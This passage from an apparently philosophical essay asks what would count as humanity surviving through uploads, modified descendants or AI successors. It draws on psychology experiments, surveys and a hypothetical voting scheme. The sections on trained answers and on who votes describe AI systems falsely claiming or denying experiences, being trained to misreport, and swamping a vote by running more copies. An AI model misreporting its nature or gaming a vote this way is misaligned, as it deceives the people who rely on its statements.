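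In practice, the people who made the promise will be dead when the question comes up. They could leave a written list of values, but the court applying it would be made up of successors, who would interpret words like "friendship" and "fairness" in their own way.

### Lists of capacities

The shortest lists name human capacities. In *On the survival of humanity*, the philosopher Frick (2020) considers whether people should keep humanity going to add more happy lives, or because humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Finneron-Burns quotes his account of what is special about humanity: complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, the ability to make and appreciate art, music and science, and a sense of history. Frick was explaining why humanity is worth keeping, but Finneron-Burns points out that if these capacities also define humanity,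 it could continue without any humans, because uploads or conscious AI systems could have them all.

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that he would be more willing to accept AI systems as humanity's successors if they were conscious, were separate individuals, and had art, science, philosophy and curiosity. In his optimistic story, AI systems and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember humans fondly. They quarrel over politics, build monuments and make art that people today would understand no better than a caveman would understand *Ulysses*. In his pessimistic story, a paperclip-making AI that isn't conscious erases all records of human history.

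Alexander notes that some items on his list would appear in almost any successor. Even a paperclip maker would study physics, because physics would help it build better paperclip machines. But music may be a by-product of the way human brains happen to work, and ruthless optimization for some other goal could remove it.

A list of capacities is a seriously flawed test of human values, because a successor that cared only about paperclips could still reason well, master every human language and predict which moral arguments would move people. The criterion therefore needs to list things that successors care about for their own sake, such as curiosity, rather than abilities such as skill at physics.

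### Attachments and Agar's relativism

People usually care about particular things, such as certain songs, a language, a town or a daughter, rather than about art or friendship in general. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial in this way, arising from the attachments and projects of the final few generations. If he is right, a list of capacities leaves out most of what would make extinction matter to the people facing it. But those attachments will belong to people who aren't born yet, so nobody can list them now.

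Nicholas Agar, who rejects enhancement far beyond present human limits, accepts species relativism. In a definition Blackford quotes, Agar describes this as the view that experiences and ways of living that members of one species properly value may have no value for members of another. Growing old alongside a friend might be an example, since wise and happy beings who never aged could see no value in it without being mistaken. Agar also fears that radically longer lives could weaken people's attachments to those they now love and the causes they now support.

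He adds that someone who chose radical enhancement would probably be glad of it afterwards, even if it was a bad choice by their earlier values, because the enhancement would have changed those values. A court should therefore give little weight to successors' satisfaction with what they have become.

Blackford doubts that there are enough shared human values for Agar's purposes. He accepts that people throughout history have valued the survival and security of their societies and parts of their own flourishing, and have shown love for their kin and some empathy for outsiders. Beyond that, he finds that values vary widely and that modern societies contain conflicts that look permanent. Human values also don't clearly include staying human, since it may be natural for people to chafe at their limits.

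People also value some openness to change in their own values. They become parents, doctors or soldiers knowing that this will change what matters to them. Successors whose values had never changed would lack something many people today have.

Blackford's short list seems to me about the right level of detail for a survival guarantee. Its security requirement rules out little, because any well-organized population of machines would protect itself, but love and empathy are harder requirements to meet.

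Some enthusiasts for the posthuman future would reject even this much. Ted Chu wants humans to create non-biological "cosmic beings" and holds that happiness and peace matter only as steps towards them. Blackford, who criticizes Chu's manifesto, replies that people have no obligation to adopt a goal that serves none of their existing values. Chu's plan shouldn't count as fulfilling a promise made to humans merely because the beings would be magnificent.

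In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that the imminent disappearance of the human race would threaten people's ability to treat other things as mattering, more than the prospect of their own deaths would. Asking the same question about a change of values might show which attachments matter most. A composer might keep working if she learned that her listeners in 200 years would have redesigned ears and still cry at a slow movement. She might well stop if they would only store the file. Her choice would show what she cares about, though it wouldn't prove that humanity had ended in the second case.

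### Moral character and identity in experiments

Psychologists have measured which changes make people doubt that someone is still the same person. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, an accountant who needs new brain tissue after a car crash. Each participant read one of five endings. In one, Jim was unchanged after surgery. In each of the others, he had lost one thing, which was his ability to recognize objects, his memories, his desires or his moral conscience. They then rated the statement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), with 4 as neutral.

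In another of their studies, 209 people rated how much a pill would change someone if it removed a single trait. In a third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much various changes would affect the friend's "true self".

| What changed | Jim's surgery (1 to 7) | Pill (0 to 100%) | Old friend (0 to 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 4.8 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Personality | Not tested | 51.8 | 45.3 |
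| Memory | 3.7 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Desires and preferences | 3.7 | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Perception or object recognition | 2.7 | 37.7 | 29.7 |

Jim scored 2.3 when the surgery left his mind unchanged. Moral traits also ranked first in two further studies, one about souls moving between bodies and one about reincarnation. When 118 people chose which of two traits would survive reincarnation, they picked honesty in 89% of the trials that offered it and intelligence in 38% of the trials that offered it.

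People seem to have been thinking about relationships. A pill that removed the ability to recognize loved ones scored 69%, compared with 19% for one that removed the ability to recognize celebrities. Memories of time with parents mattered far more than memories of commuting.

The main finding has held up. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, replicated it and also compared morality with ideology and religion. In a review of related work, Strohminger and colleagues (2017) reported that people in different cultures see the true self as moral and good, in both themselves and others. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Lee and Feldman (2025) again found that people see good changes as truer to the self than bad ones. On one measure, however, the effect was about half its original size.

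Still, 4.8 is not far above neutral, so participants leaned only mildly towards saying that Jim was gone. The pill study asked how much someone had changed, and a man can change by 60% and still be the same person, who owes his old debts. People who say "he's a different person since the war", for example, don't mean that the man who went to war is dead.

Groups and institutions resemble humanity more than Jim does. De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues (2015), in *Normative judgments and individual essence*, analyzed answers from 234 people who had read about a nation, a band, a university, a conference or a scientific paper that got better or worse. In the nation example, most regional governments switched to teaching either free expression or discrimination against people who were different. On a 7-point scale, where higher scores meant the thing was no longer the same, deterioration averaged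 5.67 and improvement 4.99.

Both averages are above the midpoint. Participants tended to say the original was gone even when the change was for the better, so a guarantee based on their intuitions could fail if humanity improved too much.

In a second study, with 244 people, judgments varied with the judges' own politics. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to say that something had lost its identity when it became more liberal, and liberals were more likely to say so when it became more conservative. Both correlations were modest, at about 0.25. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that judgments about persons also depend on who is judging. People who scored higher on a measure of mild psychopathic traits gave morality less extra weight, and sometimes none.

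Rose, Schaffer and Tobia, in *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, think that purpose explains these results better than goodness does. They asked people about a Nazi-era institute that taught academic subjects and propaganda, and then changed. Among the 293 people whose answers they analyzed, agreement that the old institute still existed averaged 4.24 out of 7 if it went on teaching and 2.75 if it became an aid organization or a weapons laboratory. Whether the change was morally better or worse made a smaller difference (3.83 against 3.15). Across their experiments, any effect of goodness disappeared once they took purpose into account.

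That explanation makes the intuitions harder to apply to humanity, because people disagree about whether humanity has a purpose. It also makes the intuitions look less trustworthy. Rose had earlier told participants about a rock that supplied minerals to micro-organisms. Whether they thought the rock still existed depended on whether it went on supplying minerals, and whether it had been dented or ground to powder made no detectable difference. Two of the three authors conclude that philosophers should ignore such judgments when they ask what really persists.

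Public reactions matter to the criterion of recognizable values because it refers to what people would recognize. The experiments give some reason to put concern for others near the top of the list, ahead of tastes and skills. But none of them tested judgments about a species, and the second study by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that people today would split along political lines when judging the same successors.

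### The view from 1500

We can test the criterion on past generations because we know how their descendants turned out. A devout European villager in 1500 would probably have thought that the fate of the soul mattered more than anything in this life, that rulers should punish heresy and that wives should obey their husbands. If someone had shown him a modern city, with its empty churches, unmarried couples and female judges, he might have said that its people had abandoned everything that mattered.

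Blackford observes that if earlier generations had foreseen such changes, they might have prevented many that people now welcome, such as the decline of sexual taboos and of many old reasons for war. If the villagers had written a survival guarantee around their own values, a court applying it today might declare humanity extinct, which would clearly be a false refusal.

A defender of the criterion can answer that the villager would recognize much of what he saw if he stayed for a week. He would see parents frightened for a sick child, friends helping each other move house, people weeping at funerals, and people arguing about who had cheated whom. At that level of description, people in 1500 and people today care about much the same things.

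But a description broad enough to let us in may also let in the AI systems of the comparison case.

| What the list contains | People today, judged from 1500 | The paperclip maker | AI systems trained on human culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacities, such as reasoning and language | Pass | Passes on most items | Pass |
| Broad concerns, such as love, fairness and beauty | Pass | Fails | Pass if they really care |
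| Particular attachments, such as a faith or a body of songs | Mostly fail | Fails | Could pass on some items |

The last row is a little surprising because systems trained on everything people have written might be more devoted to Homer or the Psalms than most living people are. Making the list more specific therefore wouldn't reliably exclude them.

Relying on the villager's judgment after reflection doesn't solve the problem either. He might have come to accept religious toleration if he had heard the arguments and seen the wars of the next 150 years. We can easily assume he would have, because we would like him to agree with us. People in the year 2500 may likewise assume that we would come to agree with them, whatever they have turned into.

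### Successors built to share human values

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose deliberately building something much like the comparison case. They imagine a slow threat that humans can't stop, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses. In the time left, engineers would build humanoid robots to inherit what is best in humanity.

Some of the robots would each imitate a particular person, an idea that Lavazza and Vilaça take from *Klara and the Sun*, Kazuo Ishiguro's novel in which a robot studies a sick girl so it can replace her. Each would hold that person's memories as stories, pictures, sounds and smells, and copy the person's character and habits. Others would follow average human psychology and would not continue any particular person. A machine-learning algorithm would choose the traits common to them all, which would presumably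 include rationality, an aversion to harming others and a tendency to appreciate what humans appreciate.

These robots would meet the criterion by design, at least as far as anyone could tell from their behavior. They might even meet it better than people do, since the algorithm would select for humanity's good side. Any list that leaves out human vices would have this result, because a careful imitation of human ideals will match it more closely than humans do.

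Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots probably wouldn't be conscious in the way humans are. They argue that a world of such robots would still preserve part of the value that extinction would otherwise destroy, and that the robots might later restart biological life and recover the rest. But they describe the robots as coming after human extinction, so they don't treat building them as a way for humanity to survive.

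A reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), also doubts that unconscious successors would preserve much value. It asks how many people would want extra years of life as something like sleepwalkers, gaining encyclopedic knowledge or mastering the piano without being aware of any of it. It also describes a world in which systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, take science and culture to new heights with no conscious observer. I find the sleepwalker example persuasive because it removes experience but keeps every achievement, and very little of the appeal remains.

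The same doubt affects the criterion itself, which requires successors to care. A robot that isn't conscious would meet it if caring about a child is only a disposition to protect and comfort the child, but not if caring involves feeling something. Interviewing the robot wouldn't settle whether it feels anything. Lavazza and Vilaça mention a test for machine consciousness that asks a system about ideas such as reincarnation and out-of-body experience, and they think advanced language models could easily pass it unless their training prevented them. A system that had learned from millions of love letters could answer questions about love just as easily.

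The reply is that the case for building successors would be much stronger if they were conscious. That may be true, but it doesn't solve the problem of false acceptance. Conscious AI systems that sincerely loved music and each other would fully meet the criterion, and it would still be doubtful whether humanity had survived in them.

### Shared values as a necessary condition

Alexander feels this doubt himself. He writes that something in him would resist even if the AI systems were conscious individuals who cared about art and philosophy. He compares them to an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than humans and have hopes and dreams, yet he expects nearly everyone would want the humans to win.

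His explanation is that the aliens would be violating people's rights to life, liberty and property, and he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it didn't happen by force. But force isn't the whole explanation. Suppose a disease killed the last human, and peaceful aliens landed a year later, learned to play Bach and were moved by the music. Nobody would have wronged anyone, but humanity would still be extinct, even though the aliens shared much of what humans care about.

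Part of the reason may be how people value humanity. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes a view on which it is fitting to value humanity conservatively, which means wanting to keep a valuable thing that already exists. If a museum let a Vermeer burn and bought an equally beautiful painting with the insurance money, it would replace some of the lost value but would not conserve the Vermeer. On this view, successors who merely had the right values would likewise replace some of humanity's value without conserving humanity.

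The natural repair is to treat shared values as necessary for humanity to survive, but not sufficient. Successors would also need some other link to the people of today. This requirement excludes the aliens. It also excludes the AI systems if they lack that link, but then the link is what excludes them, rather than anything about their values.

It isn't obvious that shared values are necessary, either. If a regime raised every child for a century to care about nothing but obedience, its subjects might lack the values on any reasonable list, but their grandchildren might fall in love and write songs once the regime ended. A better condition would require successors to care about the essential things or be capable of coming to care about them. The regime's subjects would meet this condition, but people whose brains could no longer form attachments would not.

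Someone could still claim that humanity had survived in those people and only lost its worth, and I don't know of an argument that would refute this. But a society can decide that its promise of survival doesn't include survival of that kind, and a values condition would then protect the society from normative extinction.

### Uploads and modified descendants

Newly scanned uploads would easily meet this criterion if they were conscious, because the copying preserves their values. But uploads wouldn't need to eat, grow old or give birth, so concerns that depend on these things might fade over time. This could happen quickly if the uploads ran fast. If an upload lost 0.1% of its remaining original concerns in each year it experienced, half would be gone after 693 such years. At a thousand times normal speed, that would take a little over eight months.

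The population's values could shift even if no individual upload's values changed. Suppose that one upload in 100 would gladly give up all its friends for work, and that employers copy these uploads so often that their numbers double every year relative to the rest. After ten years there would be 1,024 of them for every 99 others, or 91% of the population. A court would therefore have to test the uploads repeatedly against the original list, and examine the whole population as well as the people who were uploaded first.

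The digital minds that uploads create could also pass a test of recognizable human values if the uploads gave them human concerns. But conscious AI systems with the same concerns would pass too, so shared values can't explain why the uploads' creations should count as surviving humanity when those systems don't.

Whether the heavily modified descendants meet this criterion depends on the edits. They feel and reason differently from people today, which could mean that they grieve less and remember more, or that they no longer care whether their children live. Blackford worries about a future in which humans and posthumans don't return each other's spontaneous empathy, so mutual empathy would be a good test here. If people today could read the diaries of generation 40 and feel for the writers, and generation 40 could do the same with ours, the descendants should pass, even if their culture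 seemed strange to us. If the edits had removed their ability to reason or to love, they should fail. Only this criterion, of the four so far, distinguishes between these two versions of the case.

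## Self-identification and recognition by others

An outsider can apply the criteria of descent, psychological continuity, gradual change and shared values by studying what successors are like and how they came to exist. Self-identification depends instead on the successors' own view, so they count as humanity if they regard themselves as humanity and its past as their own. This has some appeal. If a distant population mourned the dead of the twentieth century's wars and taught its children about the first farmers as their own people, telling them they weren't human would seem presumptuous.

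People who appeal to identification may have any of these tests in mind:

- Self-naming: the successors sincerely regard themselves as humanity.
- Acceptance: unmodified humans regard the successors as humanity.
- Mutual recognition: the successors and the unmodified humans each regard the other as belonging to the same humanity as themselves.

Uploads can pass the self-naming and acceptance tests but fail mutual recognition. They might call themselves humanity, and people in ordinary bodies might agree, while the uploads regard those people as intelligent livestock.

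### Nations and species

The best support for these tests comes from theories of nations. In *National Self-Determination*, Margalit and Raz (1990) ask what kind of group could have a right to govern itself. They describe groups with a common culture that covers much of life and shapes whoever grows up in it. Belonging to such a group matters to members' sense of who they are and depends partly on members recognizing one another.

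They contrast such groups with the fiction-reading public, which includes anyone who reads novels, whether or not other readers know it. Someone whom other Irish people refuse to recognize as Irish, however, is at best a marginal or problematic member of the group.

Recognition by others is only one condition of membership. Margalit and Raz note that people normally have grounds for recognizing someone as a member, such as birth or a shared culture. If a man asks why his neighbors consider him Irish, they should be able to give a reason, such as that he grew up in Ireland, rather than just repeat that they do. Anyone who recognizes uploads as human should likewise be able to give a reason, and it will probably be one of the other criteria.

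Margalit and Raz hold that membership in a group depends on belonging, not achievement, so an Irishman doesn't have to be a good Irishman. This part of their theory applies well to humanity too. A newborn or a patient in a coma doesn't have to accomplish anything to be human, and successors can't come to count as human by doing better science than people do.

Members of a large group can't all know one another, so they rely on general signs such as manners, vocabulary and ceremonies to tell who is "one of us". Humans have mostly relied on faces and voices to recognize one another as human. Uploads may have no faces, and AI systems trained on human culture could most easily produce the signs that remain, such as jokes and shared references.

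The comparison with nationality fits badly in other ways. Nationality is one of the main ways people sort each other, but hardly anyone introduces themselves as a human being, because everyone they meet is one. That might change if people lived among uploads.

A more serious difference is that a nation exists partly because people think it does. If nobody thought of anyone as Irish, there would arguably be no Irish nation. By contrast, people living 100,000 years ago were human even though they presumably had no idea of humanity as a whole. Slaveholders who denied that the people they enslaved were fully human were wrong, and their denial did not make those people marginal members of humanity. If denying recognition can't take someone's humanity away, it is hard to see how recognition alone could confer it.

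Margalit and Raz wanted to explain why certain groups matter to their members' well-being, and they say their criteria are not meant as legal definitions. Vague criteria are enough for their purpose, but a court applying a survival guarantee needs more precise ones.

### Trained and designed answers

A one-line program can print "I am human", but nobody would consider it human, so self-identification must be sincere to count. Sincerity is hard to check in beings whose makers chose what they would say.

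The AI systems in the comparison case might use "we" to mean humanity even without special training, because they learned from text written by people, who often use the word that way. Developers could strengthen or remove the habit in later training.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts from fields including philosophy, AI research and forecasting on a closely related problem, how often AI systems would misreport whether they have experiences. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked about the situation ten years after the first digital mind. The median forecasts were that 14% of AI systems built to interact socially would systematically claim experiences they didn't have, and that 11.5% of digital minds would falsely deny having experiences.

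The experts' reasons for doubting AI systems' claims about consciousness apply just as well to claims about being human. Systems may claim to be conscious because customers want companions that seem conscious, or because their training data contains many statements by conscious people. Companies may also train systems to deny having experiences because they fear regulation or public discomfort. Similarly, if humans were entitled to wages and uploads were not, an employer could have a motive to train uploads to deny being human. Under self-naming, whoever controlled the training would decide whether the uploads counted as human.

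One reply is that human children also learn from adults that they are human, and being taught a belief doesn't make it insincere or false. That is right, but a child's humanity doesn't depend on what she is taught. A girl raised to believe she was a visiting angel would still be human. On this comparison, a taught belief can be sincere and true, but it is irrelevant to whether the believer is human.

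### Dropping the name

Successors could also stop calling themselves human while keeping everything else. Suppose the fortieth generation of heavily modified descendants loves its children, reads Homer and can trace its ancestry to people alive today, but uses a new name for itself because "human" has become associated with wars fought five generations earlier. If survival literally depended on what successors called themselves, humanity would become extinct when the new name caught on.

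Persia remained the same country when it asked foreign governments to call it Iran in 1935. Similarly, a sensible test of self-identification would depend on whether the successors treat the human past as theirs, not on whether they call themselves human. They might keep up old graves, honor treaties their ancestors signed, or feel ashamed of what those ancestors did.

This version is better, but successors can also reject the past. Revolutionaries have declared a new beginning and disowned everything before it, but they were still the children of the people they disowned. If generation 40 did the same, its members would be ungrateful or perhaps badly educated, but that alone would not show that humanity had ended.

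### Who votes

Acceptance and mutual recognition both depend on the opinions of humans, so someone has to decide whose opinions count. If only humans may vote on whether uploads are human, the organizers must answer that question before the vote to decide whether uploads are eligible. If everyone who claims to be human may vote, AI systems can make that claim and decide the result by running more copies of themselves.

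Caviola and Saad also had to choose whose views to count in their survey. They asked experts what proportion of "citizens" would believe in digital minds, and told them to count only biological human adults. That restriction is harmless in a forecast of public opinion, but it would decide much of the result in advance in a vote on who is human.

A society could avoid the circularity by starting with people whose humanity nobody disputes and letting them admit others, who could then vote on later applicants. But the outcome can depend on the order of the votes.

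Suppose there are 100 unmodified people, 80 uploads and 200 AI systems. The people are the only members at first, and existing members admit new groups by simple majority. Sixty of the people would accept the uploads, and 30 would accept the AI systems. If the AI systems apply first, they lose by 30 votes to 70. If the uploads apply first, they win by 60 to 40 and join the electorate. When the AI systems then apply, the original 100 people still vote 30 to 70, but 75 of the uploads support the AI systems, which win with 105 votes out of 180. The AI systems now hold 200 of the 380 votes, so they could decide every later application by themselves.

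A stricter rule would leave the decision permanently with the original 100. But they will die, and no unmodified people are left to ask in the cases of the uploads, the modified descendants and the AI systems. Acceptance would then have to mean what people today say in advance about beings they have never met.

### The "real humans"

Unmodified people might survive alongside modified ones. In *Cyborgs v ‘holdout humans’*, Sandberg, who researches human enhancement, imagines how the species might look after a million years. He expects that some people will refuse enhancement on principle, even if it becomes as cheap and common as mobile phones, and will build their self-image around being normal. In his scenario, the most enhanced people become one or more posthuman species over many generations, while the holdouts become a separate species whose members call themselves the "real humans".

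Enhanced people and those who refuse enhancement might each claim that they alone are humanity. Suppose there are nine billion enhanced people and ten million holdouts. The holdouts say the enhanced have changed too much in body and mind to be human. The enhanced reply that humanity has always remade itself, that they are the ones still doing so, and that the holdouts are a relic of what humanity used to be.

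| Test | Holdouts | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Self-naming | Pass | Pass |
| Acceptance by unmodified humans | Pass, by their own vote | Fail |
| Mutual recognition | Fail | Fail |

If enhanced people outnumbered the last unaltered people on Earth 900 to one, and each group called the other an impostor, a test based on self-identification would count both as human. A test based on acceptance by the unaltered people would let them decide a dispute in which they have a stake. A joint vote would be no fairer, because the enhanced majority could decide that the unaltered people are not human.

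Requiring mutual recognition gives the strangest result, because neither population would count as surviving humanity. A court using this test would have to rule that humanity had ended while ten million ordinary people were still alive.

Repairing the test by requiring recognition only within each population would make it depend on self-identification again, by groups instead of individuals. The enhanced recognize one another, and so do the holdouts, so both would pass.

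The original test also gives the enhanced an incentive to kill the holdouts, who are the only unmodified humans. The enhanced can't pass while the holdouts refuse to recognize them, even if the enhanced themselves start recognizing the holdouts. If the last holdout died, the enhanced would have a stronger claim to be humanity, because everyone left would recognize them.

Sandberg thinks that, aside from immediate present-day threats, biological humans would most likely die out because of a lack of respect, tolerance and binding contracts between them and posthuman species. He compares people who remain unenhanced to the Amish, whose way of life is possible because the society around them protects it. That protection doesn't require the Amish and their neighbors to agree about how to live. Unenhanced and enhanced people could likewise sign a treaty without agreeing on who is human.

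A court could decide whether humanity had gone extinct without settling the quarrel, because the holdouts are unaltered *Homo sapiens*, but it would have to settle it to decide whether humanity had been replaced. If the enhanced are human, humanity has 9.01 billion members. If they aren't, something else has taken over nearly all of humanity's world, and the guarantee is barely intact at best. The court would have to look at ancestry, minds and values, since the two populations' opinions of each other cancel out.

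There could be more than two camps. Sandberg describes people who value "the human project", an unbroken chain from Palaeolithic ancestors to future selves. He expects they would accept humans evolving into strange new forms but think that software people and AI went too far. They would therefore recognise modified descendants but not uploads.

### Public attitudes

Researchers can measure acceptance by people today, at least roughly. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey tracks American attitudes to AI. For its 2023 supplement, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, surveyed 1,099 adults, balanced to match the census. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers. Support for global bans was higher, at 71% for a ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans" and 72% for one on "robot-human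 hybrids".

People can oppose a technology without denying that its products are human, so these figures don't necessarily show a refusal of recognition. Many people oppose human cloning, but few of them would say that a cloned child wasn't human. The phrase "AI-enhanced humans" also presupposes that the enhanced are human.

In one AIMS question that did raise the issue, respondents placed themselves between two views of uploading. The favorable view was that uploads would use fewer resources, live longer and be better able to improve the world. The unfavorable view was that uploading would mean "we are no longer truly human", change how people want to live, and distract them from improving the real world. Someone could choose the unfavorable end only because of the distraction, so the answers don't show how many people think uploads wouldn't be human.

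Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, studied fewer people in more detail. They recruited 128 participants online, who spent an average of 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two fictional uploads, one from a television comedy and one from a video game. Of these, 38% said they would upload if their body were dying, compared with just over a quarter of 82 people in an earlier study. Most considered life as an upload a new chapter, and only a minority considered it a direct continuation of their previous self.

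Most participants were also troubled at the thought of being "no longer strictly human". However, the question, which came from the video game, presented this as a fact and asked how they felt about it, so their answers don't show whether they agreed that an upload isn't strictly human.

The same study came closest to asking about humanity's survival. Participants chose the three most appealing things about uploading from a list of 13, giving three points to their favorite, two to the next and one to the third. "May allow humanity to survive" came eighth, with 48 of the 750 points. Being there for loved ones after death came first, with 165. So participants saw humanity's survival as a possible benefit of uploading, but not one of the most appealing. Nobody asked whether humanity would have survived in a world containing only uploads.

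Attitudes to milder changes follow a similar pattern. Thornton and colleagues describe a 2016 Pew Research Center poll in which about two-thirds of Americans were worried by brain chips that would improve healthy people's concentration, and would not want one. They also cite 2022 work by Sattler and Pietralla, which found that people accept neurotechnology more readily when it restores normal function than when it goes beyond it. These results concern what people would want or permit, and give little idea of whether people would stop regarding a neighbor with a brain chip as human.

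Acceptance also depends on who is judging. In *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), Michael Laakasuo describes American data in which people with more exposure to science fiction viewed uploading more favorably, and traditionally religious people less favorably. A Finnish sample disapproved of uploading whether the mind went into a computer, an android or a chimpanzee, so the objection wasn't only to silicon. PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* covers a survey of 1,007 people, in which more manipulative people tended to approve more of uploading. An observer's exposure to science fiction presumably doesn't affect whether an upload is human.

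For digital minds that were never human, there are only forecasts. The median forecasts in Caviola and Saad's expert survey were that, ten years after the first digital mind, 60% of citizens would believe such minds existed, 50% would want to protect them from harm and 30% would want to give them civil rights. About 50 of the 67 experts answered these questions, and the sample probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously. The questions also assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system, so the forecasts provide little evidence about how people would receive an uploaded relative.

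Those forecasts concern moral status, not whether digital minds are human. The same is true of the AIMS supplement's finding that about half of respondents agreed that people would have to respect the personhood of a language model that could suffer.

The evidence doesn't establish whether the public accepts or rejects uploads as surviving humanity. In a better survey, researchers would describe each case, state that no unmodified humans remained, and ask whether humanity had survived separately from whether the outcome was good.

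### Identification as evidence

Even if identifying as human doesn't make successors human, it may help a court decide whether they are. It helps less the more likely they would be to identify as human even if humanity had ended.

Suppose a court starts with even odds that a population continues humanity. If nobody has trained the population to give a particular answer, and 95% of populations that continue humanity would say they do but only 5% of the others would, then hearing this population say so raises the probability to 95%. Now suppose engineers train every population to say it continues humanity, and 80% of those that don't continue it comply. If the rate among those that do is still 95%, the same statement raises the probability only to 54%.

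A refusal would give the court stronger evidence. For example, if 5% of the populations that continue humanity and 20% of the others refused despite the training, a refusal would lower the probability that a population continues humanity from 50% to 20%. These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies in ordinary life. When the boss is in the room, an employee's complaint about the boss is much stronger evidence than praise.

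Descendants may refuse to identify with past people for innocent reasons, such as a political quarrel or a change in the language, so a refusal should lead to an inquiry before a verdict. A society that was editing its children could ask every generation the same open questions about which past people they regard as their own and what they think they owe them. If 90% of generation 12 spoke of people today as their ancestors in a way that mattered to them, and only 40% of generation 13 did, someone should find out why. The cause might be a new school curriculum, or an edit that had weakened family feeling, in which case parents could still stop using it.

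Agreement is weaker evidence when earlier edits could have shaped it, and the same is true of each generation's endorsement of the next step. Conduct is harder to fake than a statement, particularly when it requires sacrifice. Successors who paid to store nuclear waste safely because their ancestors had promised to do so would give better evidence than successors who recited the promise.

Identification also matters for a practical reason. Margalit and Raz argue that where respect and dignity are concerned, people's feelings largely determine how well they live, whether or not those feelings are justified. Uploads whom everyone treated as machines might be miserable, and might stop identifying with humanity because humans had disowned them. A society unsure whether uploads were human could decide to call them human out of decency, but it shouldn't then cite that decision as proof that it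 had kept its guarantee.

### Uploads, modified descendants and AI systems

Newly scanned uploads would almost certainly call themselves human, because they would remember being people. Uploads with no conscious experience would make the same claim, so it couldn't resolve the main doubt about uploads, which is whether they are conscious. It is unknown whether people would accept uploads as human, because nobody has asked them the right question. If no unmodified people were left, only the uploads could recognize one another as human.

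The digital minds that uploads later create don't meet the criterion of psychological continuity, and shared values don't distinguish them from AI systems with the same concerns. But if uploads raised these minds as sons and daughters, the children would grow up in a human culture among people who recognized them as their own, which is how most people come to belong to a nation. This is a reason to count them as part of humanity that doesn't depend on what they say about themselves, though it applies only if the uploads are themselves human.

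Each generation of the heavily modified descendants would probably recognize its own children, so an unbroken chain of recognition would link people today to generation 40, even if the two would have found each other repellent. If generation 40 took the human past as its own, that would modestly strengthen the case for counting it as surviving humanity, which rests on descent and shared concerns. If it disowned that past, the court should investigate before ruling, but descent and shared concerns could still be enough. If the edits had removed the ability to reason, generation 40 would have no view on the matter, and the loss of that ability would be more informative to the court than any view.

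The AI systems in the comparison case could pass the self-naming test as soon as their developers decided they should. They might also pass the acceptance test, if the last thousand people signed a declaration naming them humanity's heirs and the systems accepted the role. But an heir doesn't continue the life of the person who made the will. A childless widow who leaves her house to a hospital still dies without descendants, even if the hospital honors her memory for centuries.

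## Merged minds

People who propose any of the five criteria usually assume that humanity consists of separate people. But if engineers merged eight billion people into 800,000 minds, a friend looking for Ann would find her body alive, with a mind that remembers being Ann and 9,999 other people.

### Stages of merging

Merging could stop well short of that. It has roughly four stages:

- Fast communication: people send words, images or feelings directly from brain to brain, but they keep their own memories and make their own decisions.
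- Shared memories: whatever one member can consciously recall, the others can recall too.
- Joint decisions: the group forms intentions that no member formed alone.
- A single subject: one stream of thought and experience replaces the members' separate streams.

The order isn't fixed. A committee makes joint decisions although its members share no memories.

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes full merging as the reverse of split-brain surgery, in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that connects the two halves of the brain. Sotala and Valpola take the result of the surgery to be two conscious minds in one head. Because the intact bundle has 200 to 250 million fibers, they infer that joining two people's brains would take a number of connections of a similar order of magnitude, and probably at least millions.

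They expect a direct link of this kind to produce a mind that can attend to only one thing at a time. They propose an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that would connect to other people's extensions, so that several trains of thought could run at once. An economist and a physicist linked this way could share all their memories and still think separately, and might notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about.

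Engineers could not wire 10,000 people together pair by pair. At 200 million fibers per pair, each brain would need about two trillion fibers, more than 20 times its number of neurons. Engineers would have to connect everyone through a shared hub instead, and the hub might do much of the thinking.

*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by the philosophers Danaher and Petersen, measures merging on two scales. Rational unity is how far a group shares beliefs, desires and plans. Phenomenological unity is how far its members have the same experiences. A well-run company has some rational unity but no shared experience, while two strangers who felt the same toothache would share an experience without any rational unity.

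Danaher and Petersen call a group a hivemind in the broad sense if its members together form an additional agent of some moral significance, as couples and companies arguably do already. A group is a hivemind in the narrow sense if its members have dissolved into it, have no moral value of their own, and can't be recovered as separate agents. Danaher and Petersen see no sharp line between the two.

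People might start making joint decisions without noticing. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) points out that, under standard philosophical theories, people act jointly only if they intend to act together. It describes an experiment in which three monkeys used their brain signals to move a marker in three dimensions. Each monkey controlled only two dimensions, so none could reach the target alone. They reached it together, although no monkey knew that the others existed. People in a large network could likewise produce a decision that none of them recognized as their own. A society that waited for its members to report feeling merged might therefore wait too long.

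### Brain interfaces

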